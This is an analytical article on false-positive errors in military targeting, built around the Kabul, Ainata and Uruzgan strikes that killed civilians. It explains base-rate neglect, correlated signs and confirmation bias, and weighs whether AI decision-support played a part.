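# Wrong assumptions in military threat detection: water containers taken for explosives and marked convoys taken for the enemy

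## How an ambiguous sight is judged to be a threat

Threat detection is the use of sensor data to pick out people, vehicles and objects that may be about to attack. Much of this data is collected at a distance, through drone cameras, radar and intercepted communications. A team called a strike cell gathers it, judges a target and directs the strike. A decision-support system may help by sorting data and suggesting or ranking targets, while a person makes the decision. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) puts this use of AI among those with the most direct consequences for civilians.

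A force can judge a harmless person or object to be a threat (a false positive) or a real threat to be harmless (a false negative). *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. False negatives also kill, usually on the observer's own side. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) treats the fighter mistaken for a civilian as the gravest threat to a soldier, and notes that fighters can invite the mistake by leaving off uniforms, hiding weapons or travelling with a child. A force that demands more suspicion before it fires will make fewer false positive errors but more false negative ones, so any threshold leaves someone at risk. The law favours avoiding false positives, since it presumes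 a person to be a civilian in case of doubt.

The judgement is hard because the observer seldom sees the threat itself. A drone's camera can show a man loading containers, but it cannot show explosives inside a closed car. The loading then serves as a proxy, an observable sign used in place of the threat, and a person or a system has to infer the threat from it. That inference was wrong in Kabul in August 2021, when US forces mistook water containers for explosives.

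### From sensor to strike

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US military's joint targeting manual, lists six steps for handling targets that turn up during operations: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the find step, a sensor detects something that meets enough criteria to be worth examining. The manual calls this an "emerging target", although staff may not yet know whether it is a target. They can discard it, put it on a no-strike list or keep looking. In the fix step, they focus more sensors on it to confirm what it is and where it is, and then they track it. The target step starts with validation, a check that the object meets the commander's criteria and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and ends with approval. A unit fires only after that approval, and staff then assess the result.

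The fix step produces positive identification, the level of certainty that forces require before they treat something as a lawful target. The manual defines it by methods such as visual recognition, electronic sensing and systems that tell friend from foe, and the definition gives no numerical threshold. The manual also allows for finding and fixing to happen almost at once when one aircraft carries both the camera and the weapon, with a much shorter process of coordination and approval afterwards. This removes some of the pauses in which a colleague might have asked what else the sight could be.

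Sensor designers divide "find" and "fix" into finer levels, which Self, Miller and Dixon (2005) rewrote for the US Army in *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets*. Detection means only that something makes the observer look closer. Classification separates broad classes, such as wheeled from tracked vehicles or humans from animals. Recognition narrows the class (a tank, a person carrying a long object in two hands), and identification narrows it again. For a person, identification means telling a handgun from a mobile phone, or a rifle from a rake.

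The older ladder, from about 1992, dealt with tanks and aircraft, and at its top level the observer was supposed to know whose side the target was on. That was reasonable when a tank's model was good evidence of who owned it. Self and colleagues dropped this assumption, and the observer does not confirm allegiance at any of their levels. They add that the ladder cannot be used to decide whether someone is a combatant, because the observer has to weigh several observations together with whatever else is known about the situation. A sharper camera can therefore help an observer identify a rifle without showing whether the man holding it is an insurgent, a policeman or a shopkeeper's guard.

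### Where an assumption can enter

The judgment that an ambiguous sight is a threat can be built into a written rule. In a hypothetical operation, the guidance might classify anyone who loads containers at a suspected safe house as preparing an attack. Whoever wrote the rule drew that inference once, at a desk, and every strike cell that applies the rule relies on it. Validation may not catch a mistaken inference, because the people validating the target check it against the commander's criteria, which it meets.

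Software settings can also hide an assumption. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) analyses an idealised system that checks people against 1,000 signs and flags anyone who matches 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each sign. The chance of matching 15 signs named in advance is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>, but the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average, and roughly one in 4,400 reaches 15 by chance, so a city of a million innocent people would produce about 226 false alarms. These figures are calculated, not measured on a fielded system, but they show that the number of false alarms can depend heavily on whether the setting requires 15 specific signs or any 15.

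Training data carry the assumptions of the place and time they came from. Engineers call it distribution shift when a system is used in conditions different from those it was built or trained for. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that the US military developed its video-analysis software while car bombs were a leading danger, and that models may still reflect that threat in wars where car bombs play little part. The article connects this with the Kabul strike and with an Israeli strike near the Lebanese border in November 2023, which killed a grandmother and three granddaughters after the family had loaded water jugs into a car. It also concedes that outsiders cannot know how either force selected its target. The explanation is plausible, but the article has no evidence that it applies to either strike.

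The same article uses the phrase "misaligned assumption" for the belief that containers hold explosives or that a marked convoy is hostile. An assumption is misaligned in this sense when a targeting system, which includes people and rules as well as software, looks for a sign and misses what the sign was meant to indicate. For example, a detector could spot the loading of containers without error and still be nearly useless for finding bombs.

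Analysts are also prone to confirmation bias, the habit of reading ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes, and expertise does not cure it. *Intuitive Theories of Behavior* (Arkes and Kajdasz, 2011) describes an experiment in which 84 physicians read a case that fitted coeliac disease. Fifty got it wrong, and when researchers reviewed the reasoning of 38 of them, they found that these physicians had overlooked details that did not fit their favoured diagnosis. In another experiment, baseball experts read about a play and later "remembered" a sentence that the text had only implied, while people who knew little about baseball correctly called it new. If surveillance works the same way, an observer who has decided that a car carries a bomb may later remember seeing explosives when the screen showed containers.

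These sources of error can reinforce one another. Crootof names automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, as a primary cause of the 1988 disaster in which the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In Crootof's account, the ship's display marked the airliner with a fighter icon, and the crew fired despite data that contradicted the label. The psychologist Gary Klein, whom Collins quotes in *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research*, instead takes the official report to show a crew in the middle of a battle who held their fire until the last moment for fear of a mistake. They also had reason to expect a military aircraft, since 83% of the challenges that US ships and aircraft in the region had issued over the previous month went to Iranian military aircraft. Klein's figure is a fair objection to treating all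 expectation as bias, but it covers only aircraft that somebody had already thought worth challenging. The share of military aircraft among everything that flew that route may have been much lower.

There is little behavioural research on how readily soldiers defer to software when identifying targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public on a hypothetical identification task, with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' training appeared to make them more likely to use the advice appropriately, but the experiment could not prove that training was the reason.

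### A worked example with invented numbers

Klein's 83% is a base rate, meaning the share of real threats among everything under observation, before anyone has seen a sign. In an invented example, one watched car in 1,000 carries a bomb, and a certain sign, such as the loading of heavy containers, appears in 90% of bomb cars and 5% of ordinary ones. A car that shows the sign then has about a 1.8% chance of carrying a bomb.

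Bayes' rule gives

P(bomb | sign) = (0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8%. Counting cars makes the reason plainer. Among a million watched cars, 1,000 carry bombs and 900 of those show the sign. Of the 999,000 ordinary cars, 49,950 show it as well. The observer is looking at one of 50,850 cars, and 900 of them are dangerous.

Many people answer about 90%, because they mistake the share of bomb cars that show the sign for the share of cars with the sign that carry bombs. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) calls this the inverse fallacy and finds the same confusion in the prosecutor's fallacy in court. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer's (1999) handbook for CIA analysts, gives a military version in the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*. A pilot who identifies fighters correctly 80% of the time reports an attack by a Cambodian jet in an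 area where 85% of the jets are Vietnamese. The chance that the jet was Cambodian is 41%. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) discusses a medical problem with almost the same figures as the car example, in which one person per 1,000 has a disease and the test has a 5% rate of false positives. It recommends working in whole numbers of people instead of percentages. That often helps, though *Two base rates, two weights* cautions that the improvement is neither universal nor complete.

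Now let the observer see two more signs, each with the same 90% and 5%. If the signs are independent, meaning that among bomb cars, and likewise among ordinary cars, one sign makes the next no more likely, the suspicion builds fast:

| Signs seen | Bomb cars that show them | Ordinary cars that show them | Probability of a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 810 | 2,498 | 24% |
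| 3 | 729 | 125 | 85% |

If the signs are independent, each one multiplies the odds of a bomb by 18, which is 90 divided by 5.

Suppose instead that the three signs are loading containers, stopping at several addresses and picking up passengers, and that ordinary drivers who show one of them do so because they are out on a day of errands that involves all three. Then the 49,950 ordinary cars that showed the first sign also show the second and third, so the extra signs rule out none of them. The probability of a bomb stays near 2% (1.8% if bomb cars also show the signs together, 1.4% if they show them independently). An observer who multiplies the odds by 18 for each sign arrives at 85%, which is about fifty times too high.

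Real signs usually fall between the two extremes. If half of the ordinary drivers who show one sign also show the next, three signs bring the probability to about 5.5%, still far below 85%.

The other two inputs matter as much, and a strike cell rarely knows either of them well. A trustworthy warning about a particular group of cars might raise the base rate to one in ten, and a single sign would then give 67%. Someone who has received such a warning is right to be more alarmed by the same sight, and this part of Klein's argument is sound. The sign also becomes less informative when many ordinary cars show it. In a district where the taps have run dry, perhaps 60% of ordinary cars carry heavy containers. One sighting there raises the probability of a bomb only slightly, to about 0.15%, even though bombers behave as they did before. A rule or model tuned in the first district would keep raising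 the alarm in the second.

### Why hours of watching can add confidence and little evidence

Much of a long surveillance log may be one fact recorded many times, so the log can look like stronger proof than it is. A driver who is busy with errands at ten o'clock is probably still busy with them at eleven, so the second hour's stops add little new evidence. Pollanen gives a rough correction for signs spread over time, which divides their number by 2τ, where τ measures how long observations stay similar to earlier ones. In another invented example, 480 observations made one minute apart, with a τ of 60 minutes, count as about four independent ones.

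People do not seem to make this correction unaided. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999), another chapter of Heuer's handbook, describes an experiment in which eight experienced horse-race handicappers predicted the results of 40 past races. Each made his predictions four times, with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 items of information that he had picked as the most useful. Average accuracy stayed flat, but confidence rose at every step, from matching accuracy at 5 items to exceeding it at 40. Thirty-two psychologists who read a case file in four instalments showed much the same pattern. According to the chapter, further detail on factors already in an analyst's mental picture does little to improve accuracy but makes the conclusion seem better supported, and analysts typically form the picture first and then select the pieces that fit.

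That study tested only eight handicappers, and reading a racing form differs from watching a drone feed. Some evidence also points the other way. Arkes and Kajdasz report that social-work students gave less weight to the telling facts in client profiles when researchers added irrelevant ones. Extra material can therefore weaken a suspicion. It probably does most harm in surveillance when each new detail, such as one more stop or one more passenger, seems to fit the story the watchers already have.

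Security officials are overconfident to begin with. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) collected more than 60,000 probability estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials of NATO members and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The first error is larger, so the officials leaned towards believing things that were false. These were quick survey answers on world affairs, not targeting decisions, but a strike cell short of time has to rely on the same sort of intuition.

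Watching for longer helps when it reveals something that a bomber would do more or less often than someone running errands. Heuer's handbook compares good analysis to medical diagnosis, in which the doctor chooses the next test by how well it would distinguish between the possible illnesses. For the car, footage of the driver filling the containers from a hose would help more than six more hours of footage of stops.

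A second opinion adds less if it rests on the same evidence as the first. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems are conscious, gives the example of a reader who buys two newspapers that both took their story from one wire report. The second paper adds something, but less than an independent reporter would. In a strike cell, the two papers might be an analyst who has watched a video and a program that has processed the same video. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI recommendation as independent and so counts the shared evidence twice. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI system makes that person's decisions worse than no AI at all. When the overlap is high, the best decisions come from the person alone if the AI is weak and from the AI alone if it is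 strong enough, but never from a person with AI advice. These results come from a mathematical model, not from tests on targeting staff.

Adding more programs does not solve the problem if they tend to make the same mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million cases. When the errors were modestly correlated (0.2 on the simulation's scale), this happened about once in 2,000 cases, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 67.

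## Kabul, August 2021: water containers taken for explosives

On 29 August 2021 a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was a 43-year-old engineer at Nutrition and Education International, a food charity based in California. A strike cell had followed the car for eight hours and believed it carried explosives, but it was carrying water. In every account US officials have given, people concluded that the car carried explosives. It is not publicly known whether software contributed to that conclusion.

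Outsiders know more about this strike than about most. General Frank McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, which ran US operations in Afghanistan, went through the day almost minute by minute at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then led a second investigation and released a short fact sheet. The New York Times later obtained 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's inquiry through a freedom of information request. The intelligence reports that started the surveillance are still secret.

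### A real threat and the wrong car

After the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, US forces held little more than the airport, from which they were evacuating tens of thousands of people. On 26 August a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at one of the airport's gates. In the 36 hours before the US drone strike, commanders at the airport and the strike cell received more than 60 reports that further attacks were being prepared, with rockets, suicide vests and car bombs. Most of the reports came from intercepted signals. McKenzie said that some matched the drone surveillance and some conflicted with it.

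The reports repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, and analysts had linked a house to the plotters. On the morning of 29 August, up to six Reaper drones were watching the house when Ahmadi's car pulled up.

The warnings had some basis, because attackers fired rockets at the airport the next morning from close to the same house. Gregory (2023), in *Midnight's Victims*, reports that they used a launcher hidden in the boot of a Toyota Corolla. According to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*, Said told reporters that US forces never found the Corolla they should have been following. So the cell made a false positive error about Ahmadi and, it seems, a false negative error about somebody else. The two errors may be connected, because the drones followed the car instead of watching the house once Ahmadi drove off, and McKenzie said that limited resources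 kept the military from tracking anyone else as closely. Nobody can show that a drone left over the house would have spotted the launcher, but the hours spent on Ahmadi could not be used to look for other threats.

The house was probably the wrong one. NZ Herald, which carried the New York Times reconstruction, reports that it was most likely the home of Ahmadi's boss, the charity's country director, who had asked him to collect a laptop on the way to work. A senior US official conceded that the safe house might have been next door. The director had already reported a new neighbour, with whom he shared a wall, to the Afghan intelligence service for suspicious behaviour. In Said's view, the intelligence had probably been sound, but analysts had attached it to the wrong house and the wrong car.

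### Eight hours behind one Corolla

The table sets Central Command's timeline beside what Ahmadi's colleagues, relatives and a security camera later showed.

| Time | What the strike cell saw or heard | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | A white Corolla stops at the suspected house, and two men receive a bag | Ahmadi collects his boss's laptop |
| 9:05 | A third man gets in with a bag | Ahmadi picks up a colleague |
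| 9:35 | The men enter another compound | They arrive at the charity's office |
| 11:19 | Three men unload bags and jugs. At about this time a report arrives that an ISIS-K cell leader is dropping off supplies | The colleagues unload the car at work. The jugs may have been empty water containers |
| 12:11–1:27 | The car stops at an office building | The colleagues are out on errands, which that day included a bank and a police station, where they sought Taliban permission to go on distributing food |
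| 2:00–3:47 | Men load the boot with what analysts judge to be explosives | Ahmadi and a guard fill containers from a hose and put them in the car |
| 4:11–4:39 | Three passengers get out at separate stops | Ahmadi drops his colleagues near their homes |
| 4:51 | The car backs into a courtyard about 3 km from the airport, and a man walks up to it | Ahmadi arrives home, and his cousin and the children come out |
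| 4:53 | The missile hits the car | |

The white Corolla was a weak sign on its own. Gregory quotes the head of Kabul's traffic police, who said in 2013 that Corollas made up 80% of the city's 700,000 vehicles. If a quarter of those Corollas were white (an invented share), about 140,000 cars, or one in five, would fit the description. Even if the warning was perfectly reliable, a match would multiply the odds that a given car was the attack car by only five.

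The cell had more to go on than the car's make and colour, because a white Corolla is far rarer outside a suspected safe house than in traffic. Said thought it reasonable to treat the car as a vehicle of interest. But this additional evidence depended entirely on the house being a safe house. If it belonged to a charity director, the cell had seen an employee visiting his boss, and the car was the most common kind in the city.

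Said gave the computer bag as an example of confirmation bias. People commonly carry such bags to offices, but the airport bomber had used one three days earlier, so when the cell saw one change hands, the exchange "wasn't lost on people", as Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him.

Intercepted messages then seemed to confirm the suspicion. Besides the report about supplies, press accounts that Gregory collects describe intelligence that the plotters would meet someone on a motorcycle, and drone footage later appeared to show Ahmadi's car doing so. The official who described this to CNN gave no time or place for the meeting. If the intercepts were equally vague, a match was easy to find. In an invented example where each of 60 reports has an independent 5% chance of fitting something an innocent driver does in a day, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%,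 and on average three will. Pollanen's system had the same problem, because it accepted any 15 signs out of 1,000. A single intercept that named a street and an hour would have been stronger evidence than a dozen vague ones, but only people with access to the files know which kind the cell had.

The car was already under suspicion, and the way it was loaded led analysts to take it for a bomb. Airwars (2023), a group that monitors civilian harm, found an interview in the released pages in which an official said that one reason for the strike was how "carefully" and "gingerly" the driver loaded the car. Common Dreams, summarising the New York Times report on the same pages, adds that analysts inferred explosives from a package's size as well as its handling. People also handle full water containers carefully, because they are heavy and can spill. Ahmadi filled his at work because his neighbourhood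 was short of water. The office security camera recorded him doing it, and the footage could have shown that the containers held water rather than explosives, but the cell did not have it and US forces had nobody in the city who could go and look.

Gregory finds a telling inconsistency in McKenzie's timeline, in which the men unload "jugs" in the morning but similar objects are suspected explosives by the afternoon. If analysts used the word "jugs" at 11:19, their suspicion of the car later changed how they interpreted the same kind of object. But McKenzie gave his account nineteen days later, when he knew about the water. He described the afternoon cargo as "assessed at the time to be explosives" but did not qualify "jugs" in this way, so he may have chosen that word in hindsight. The strike cell's log would settle whether analysts used it at the time.

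Analysts also thought the car's "erratic route" showed a driver trying to evade surveillance, according to Common Dreams. Ahmadi ran an informal carpool, which he had taken over when the charity let a driver go. He drove around the city every morning to pick up colleagues and every evening to take them home.

The bag, the passengers, the stops and the containers thus had one common cause, a working day at a small charity. Like the three signs in the earlier car example, they were correlated, so together they proved hardly more than one of them alone. McKenzie explained the decision by the "cumulative force" of the day's intelligence. The reasoning probably went most wrong here, because the cell seems to have counted these signs as separate evidence when any innocent explanation of the first would also have explained the others. Nobody in the cell knew that the compound where the men unloaded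 and loaded the car was the office of an American aid group, which might have prompted such an explanation. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* calls this a remarkable failing after twenty years in Kabul.

McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, since the cell had watched for eight hours. At the same briefing he said that the military had lacked the time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning a person's routine over several days. Both statements can be true, but the eight hours covered only one day's errands, which was too little to establish a routine. A second day might have shown the same car taking the same colleagues to the same office, which would have made a car bombing seem less likely.

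### Two minutes in the courtyard

The rules of engagement required "reasonable certainty" both that the target was legitimate and that no civilians would be harmed. Many other US strikes had to meet a stricter standard of "near certainty". When the car stopped, the strike cell commander judged that the strike met the lower standard. Major General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the ground forces at the airport, asked several questions and then agreed.

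The cell had a reason to act at once. The car was parked in a walled courtyard, and a missile or a bomb would endanger more people if the car returned to busy streets. McKenzie also feared that it could reach the airport "in a matter of moments". Daniel Davis, a retired lieutenant colonel whom Gregory quotes, replies that the car was parked well away from any American and that a little patience would have shown it was no threat. A reporter who had been at the airport told Said that even short drives could take an hour in the chaos of those days. If so, the cell had more time than it thought. It could still fear a bomb going off in traffic, but that fear was only as well founded as the belief that the car carried a bomb.

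The cell reported two adult men at the scene, the driver and one who approached the car, and judged the second to be a co-conspirator. He was Ahmadi's cousin Naser, who had once worked as a contractor for the US military. The cell suspected him only because of its mistake about the driver and where Naser was standing.

Ahmadi had sounded his horn on arrival, as he usually did. His son Farzad climbed onto his lap, and other children came out to watch him park. Said's investigators found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though he said that this was "100 percent not obvious" to anyone who was not looking for it. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports his conclusion that nobody noticed the child in real time. Part of the reason, according to the released pages, is that trees and an overhanging roof blocked some of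 the drones' view. Four adults and two children were visible nine seconds before the launch.

The CIA had its own drone over the car. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that the agency warned of civilians, possibly including children in the car, just after the launch and seconds before the missile hit. Their sources could not say whether the military had told the agency that it was about to fire. The military support teams who operated the surveillance aircraft could pass extra context to the strike cell only through a secure chat. Typed messages are a poor way to interrupt a two-minute decision, though the public summaries do not show which message, if any, went unread.

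Said noted that the reviewers who later found the child knew that children had died and were looking for them. Gregory objects that the staff who screen drone video are also supposed to look for civilians before a strike. Both are right about the facts. What each group expected affected what it saw, and before the strike the staff expected a bomber and an accomplice.

### A fireball read as proof of a bomb

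The explosion then seemed to prove the cell right. The video showed a fireball much larger than a Hellfire missile should produce, and a service member said in the released pages that "the explosions were massive". On the day of the strike, a Central Command spokesman cited significant secondary explosions as evidence that the car had held a substantial amount of explosive material. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous" and argued that the secondary explosions made it reasonable to conclude that the car had held explosives.

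The argument also depends on the premise that a car without a bomb would not have burned like that. Outsiders doubted this almost immediately. Forever Wars' *Victims of A Drone Strike, Momentarily Visible* recounts an early briefing at which a reporter told Pentagon officials that a former bomb-disposal technician had studied photographs of the scene and found none of the usual marks of a second explosion. The reporter asked whether a fuel tank could have caught fire, but Major General Hank Taylor of the Joint Staff held to the official account. Explosives experts who spoke to the Washington Post and the New York Times noted that nearby trees had kept some of their leaves and that the surrounding buildings still stood.

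Central Command's inquiry eventually reached much the same conclusion, that the missile had most likely ignited gas from a propane tank just behind the car. This would have sent a brief, massive fireball straight up from the courtyard. The inquiry could not rule out a small amount of explosive material. An official told CNN that infrared footage showed something more like a flare-up than an explosion, according to East Idaho News' *US military admits it killed 10 civilians and targeted wrong vehicle*.

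Misreading the wreckage killed nobody, but it could have hidden the earlier mistake of choosing the wrong target. The military can discover such a mistake when it assesses a strike afterwards. In Kabul, the assessment was not an independent check, because the belief that led the military to target the car also shaped how it read the wreckage. If reporters had not been in the city, the strike might have been recorded as a success and as evidence that carefully loaded containers are a sign of explosives. Just Security asks how many earlier strikes on supposed bomb-makers were judged correct because of a burning gas tank, but no public figure exists.

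Evidence that children had died spread through the military more slowly than the claim that the car carried explosives. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that six of nine witnesses in the released pages learned of possible civilian deaths soon after the strike, one after about 20 minutes. Within three hours, analysts believed that three children had died. The spokesman said that day that the military was assessing the possibility of civilian casualties but had no indications of any. On 17 September, a week after the New York Times had identified Ahmadi, McKenzie withdrew the claim that the car was a threat.

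### The finding of no violation of law

In a 45-day investigation, Said's team interviewed 29 people, including 22 directly involved in the strike, and reconstructed the events without relying on Central Command's inquiry. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (CIVCAS means civilian casualties) attributes the strike to execution errors "combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". It found no violation of law, including the law of war. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said found no individual conduct amounting to criminal negligence and called the failure an "aggregate process breakdown". He recommended measures against confirmation bias, including a red team to argue against the prevailing reading of the intelligence. The Pentagon later said it would punish nobody.

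There is a fair case for Said's conclusion, because criminal negligence requires more than a terrible mistake, which people can make honestly. The people he interviewed had lost 13 colleagues three days before the strike and had received dozens of warnings, some of which were confirmed by the rockets of 30 August. Said told reporters that he had weeks to study data that the cell had to assess in hours. Lambert (2021), in *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, reports that Said also found no sign that officials had twisted information in the false statements that followed.

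The public reasoning relies too heavily on what the cell sincerely believed. Confirmation bias produces sincere belief, so excusing a team because it was convinced can mean excusing it because of the bias that misled it. Beyond sincerity, the law of war requires attackers to presume civilian status and do everything feasible to verify a target. Said may have tested the strike against those duties in the classified report, but the fact sheet does not show how. It says only that the use of the rules of engagement was "understandable" given the information and the perceived threat.

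Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee and had been briefed on the strike, said that the public summary left serious concerns unaddressed. The political scientist Micah Zenko told The Intercept that such incidents nearly always begin with a faulty assessment of intelligence, the part of the process that the government will not discuss. Just Security criticized the method. A soldier at a checkpoint who fires on a speeding car has only seconds to decide, but drone strikes follow procedures that the military had refined over two decades, and it is hard to see why those procedures still had no guard against such a familiar bias.

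Said called the strike unique and limited his recommendations to urgent, defensive strikes in cities. Other declassified files Airwars has studied suggest this limit is too narrow. In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, the US-led coalition killed a child whom observers had taken for "an unknown heavy object" that someone was dragging. Reviewers recognised a small person when they replayed the video on a 62-inch television. In Raqqa, Syria, in December 2016, the coalition watched a building for six hours, wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests, and killed at least seven civilians. These cases show that the error has also happened outside an emergency evacuation, but not how common it is, because Airwars chose them for their resemblance to Kabul.

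### Ainata, November 2023

Gregory asks what Ahmadi could have done to convince his unseen watchers that he was a civilian. In southern Lebanon on 5 November 2023, the journalist Samir Ayoub knew that a drone was overhead and tried to show that his family were civilians. He was helping his sister's family leave for Beirut after heavy Israeli shelling nearby. He said afterwards that he had told the three girls to play in front of the car so that the drone's operators would see there were children in it. An Israeli strike hit the car near the village of Ainata. It killed Rimas, Taline and Liane Chour, aged 14, 12 and 10, and their grandmother Samira Ayoub, and wounded their mother, who was driving. Ayoub was in the car in front.

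Human Rights Watch (2023) interviewed Ayoub and a rescue worker and checked videos of the aftermath. It also obtained security camera footage from a shop in Aitaroun where the two cars had stopped shortly before the strike, about 1.7 km from the site. The footage shows the mother and Liane leaving the shop with Ayoub. It also shows at least two girls in the back seat of the car and two women in the front. This establishes what a person at street level could have seen, but not what the drone recorded or whether anyone was watching its video at that moment.

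The Israeli military said that evening that it had struck "a suspicious vehicle containing several terrorists" and was examining the claim that civilians had been inside. Human Rights Watch, which found no military target in the area, said the military had offered no further evidence and called for the attack to be investigated as an apparent war crime. The reasons for suspecting the vehicle are not public, so what the military saw cannot be separated from what it inferred, as it can be for the Kabul strike.

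The mention of water jugs comes from the 2026 Just Security article on targeting algorithms, and a search found no earlier source. Human Rights Watch describes the stop at the shop in some detail but does not mention water. The Lebanese broadcaster LBCI says that the family bought "necessities" at a supermarket in Aitaroun after spending the day collecting books and winter supplies from their home. The purchases may have included water, since people leaving a war zone often carry it. The jugs remain unconfirmed, and the Israeli statement does not suggest that the car's cargo was the reason for the attack.

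### Did software match both cars to a car-bomb pattern?

Just Security suggests that software matched both cars to a car-bomb pattern, but it has no direct evidence for this. The suggestion can be true of Kabul only if software was analysing the relevant video and its output influenced the people who chose the target. The known sequence of events counts against the simplest version of the suggestion.

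McKenzie said that the military selected the car because of its movement at a location already under surveillance. The selection happened at 8:52 and the first containers appear in the timeline at 11:19, so a program that looked for containers cannot have picked out the car. The loading that analysts took for explosives came after two o'clock, when the drones had been following Ahmadi for at least five hours. Such a program could still have flagged the loading and strengthened the suspicion. The public summaries do not rule this out, and Said declined to discuss methods and techniques. But the known reasons, such as the careful handling and the erratic route, are ones that people gave in interviews.

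Distribution shift is also a poor explanation for Kabul, because the war there had not changed. Car bombs had been part of the US military's twenty-year war, and intelligence that week warned of one. An analyst with no software would have been thinking about car bombs. Just Security also notes that the inspector general cited confirmation bias, which it describes as a common problem with AI. But he used the term for how analysts interpreted Ahmadi's movements, so it isn't evidence that AI was involved.

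The Ainata strike would fit the hypothesis better, because car bombs were not a prominent threat on that border, but the evidence there is even weaker. The jugs are unconfirmed, and the military's stated reason concerned the people in the car. Press reports described Israel's use of AI-assisted targeting in the early weeks of the war, but they do not show that it was used in this strike. The article mentions Israel's partnership with Palantir, the company that develops the US military's Maven system, but says the two sides agreed to that partnership after the strike. An Israeli system would therefore have to have acquired a car-bomb pattern some other way, and the article does not suggest how.

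Records of what any software flagged, when, and who saw the result could confirm or refute the idea for each strike. Just Security proposes that Congress require the Pentagon, when civilians are harmed, to disclose whether targeting algorithms were involved, even if the algorithms only supported a human decision. Such disclosures would settle the question for future American strikes, but the rule would not apply to Israeli ones.

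## Uruzgan, February 2010: three civilian vehicles taken for an attacking force

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters fired missiles and rockets at a pickup and two SUVs carrying more than 30 civilians through Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12. A US special forces team in a village some kilometres away believed that the vehicles held Taliban fighters who were trying to outflank it. A Predator drone crew in Nevada had watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours and had contributed to that belief. People made this mistake, and the published accounts mention no software that classified the vehicles or proposed them as a target.

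The public has a timeline and summaries of the Kabul strike, but it can read what people said while they were making decisions in Uruzgan. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011), in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, published the military's transcript of the radio and cockpit conversations, which the Los Angeles Times obtained through a freedom of information request. The Defense Department released the investigation file a month later, and the ACLU hosts it in 28 parts as *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011). According to Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, no other public record shows a military drone crew at work during a live operation.

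### Real warnings and unconnected vehicles

Gregory reconstructs the night from that file in *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020). Twelve special forces soldiers and about 50 Afghan police and troops landed near the village of Khod at three in the morning to look for a bomb factory. They were not allowed to start searching until after six. The Taliban knew they were coming, and the team's radios soon picked up calls for fighters to gather. At 4:45 the team's commander reported messages about two groups, one to the north and one to the south, planning to surround his force. Nine minutes later an AC-130 gunship found three vehicles to the north, driving towards the village.

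The passengers were on their way to look for work in Iran, return to university, buy stock for their shops, see doctors and visit relatives. Most were Hazaras, a people the Taliban had persecuted, and they travelled together for safety, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

The radio messages were good evidence that somebody was planning an attack, but nothing linked them to these vehicles except that both were in the same area. The commander later testified that every transmission had "an equal ground reaction". At 5:26, for example, the team heard what sounded like fighters getting into vehicles just as the passengers were climbing back into theirs, a moment the gunship's commander remembered as striking. But with constant radio traffic and frequent stops over several hours, a few such matches would probably occur by chance, as they could have with the 60 reports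 in Kabul.

An Air Force sergeant on the ground (here called the controller) relayed messages between the commander and the aircraft. He decided the vehicles were hostile as soon as the gunship reported them. He radioed, "Those vehicles are bad", and added that the team would have to work on getting "enough to engage".

The rules of engagement allowed US forces to attack before an enemy fired if the enemy showed "hostile intent". They defined this as a threat of imminent force, and specified that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". They also required positive identification of the target with "reasonable certainty", the same standard as in the Kabul strike. Holder finds that in practice the staff looked for weapons, passengers who were all men of fighting age, and movement that resembled the start of an attack.

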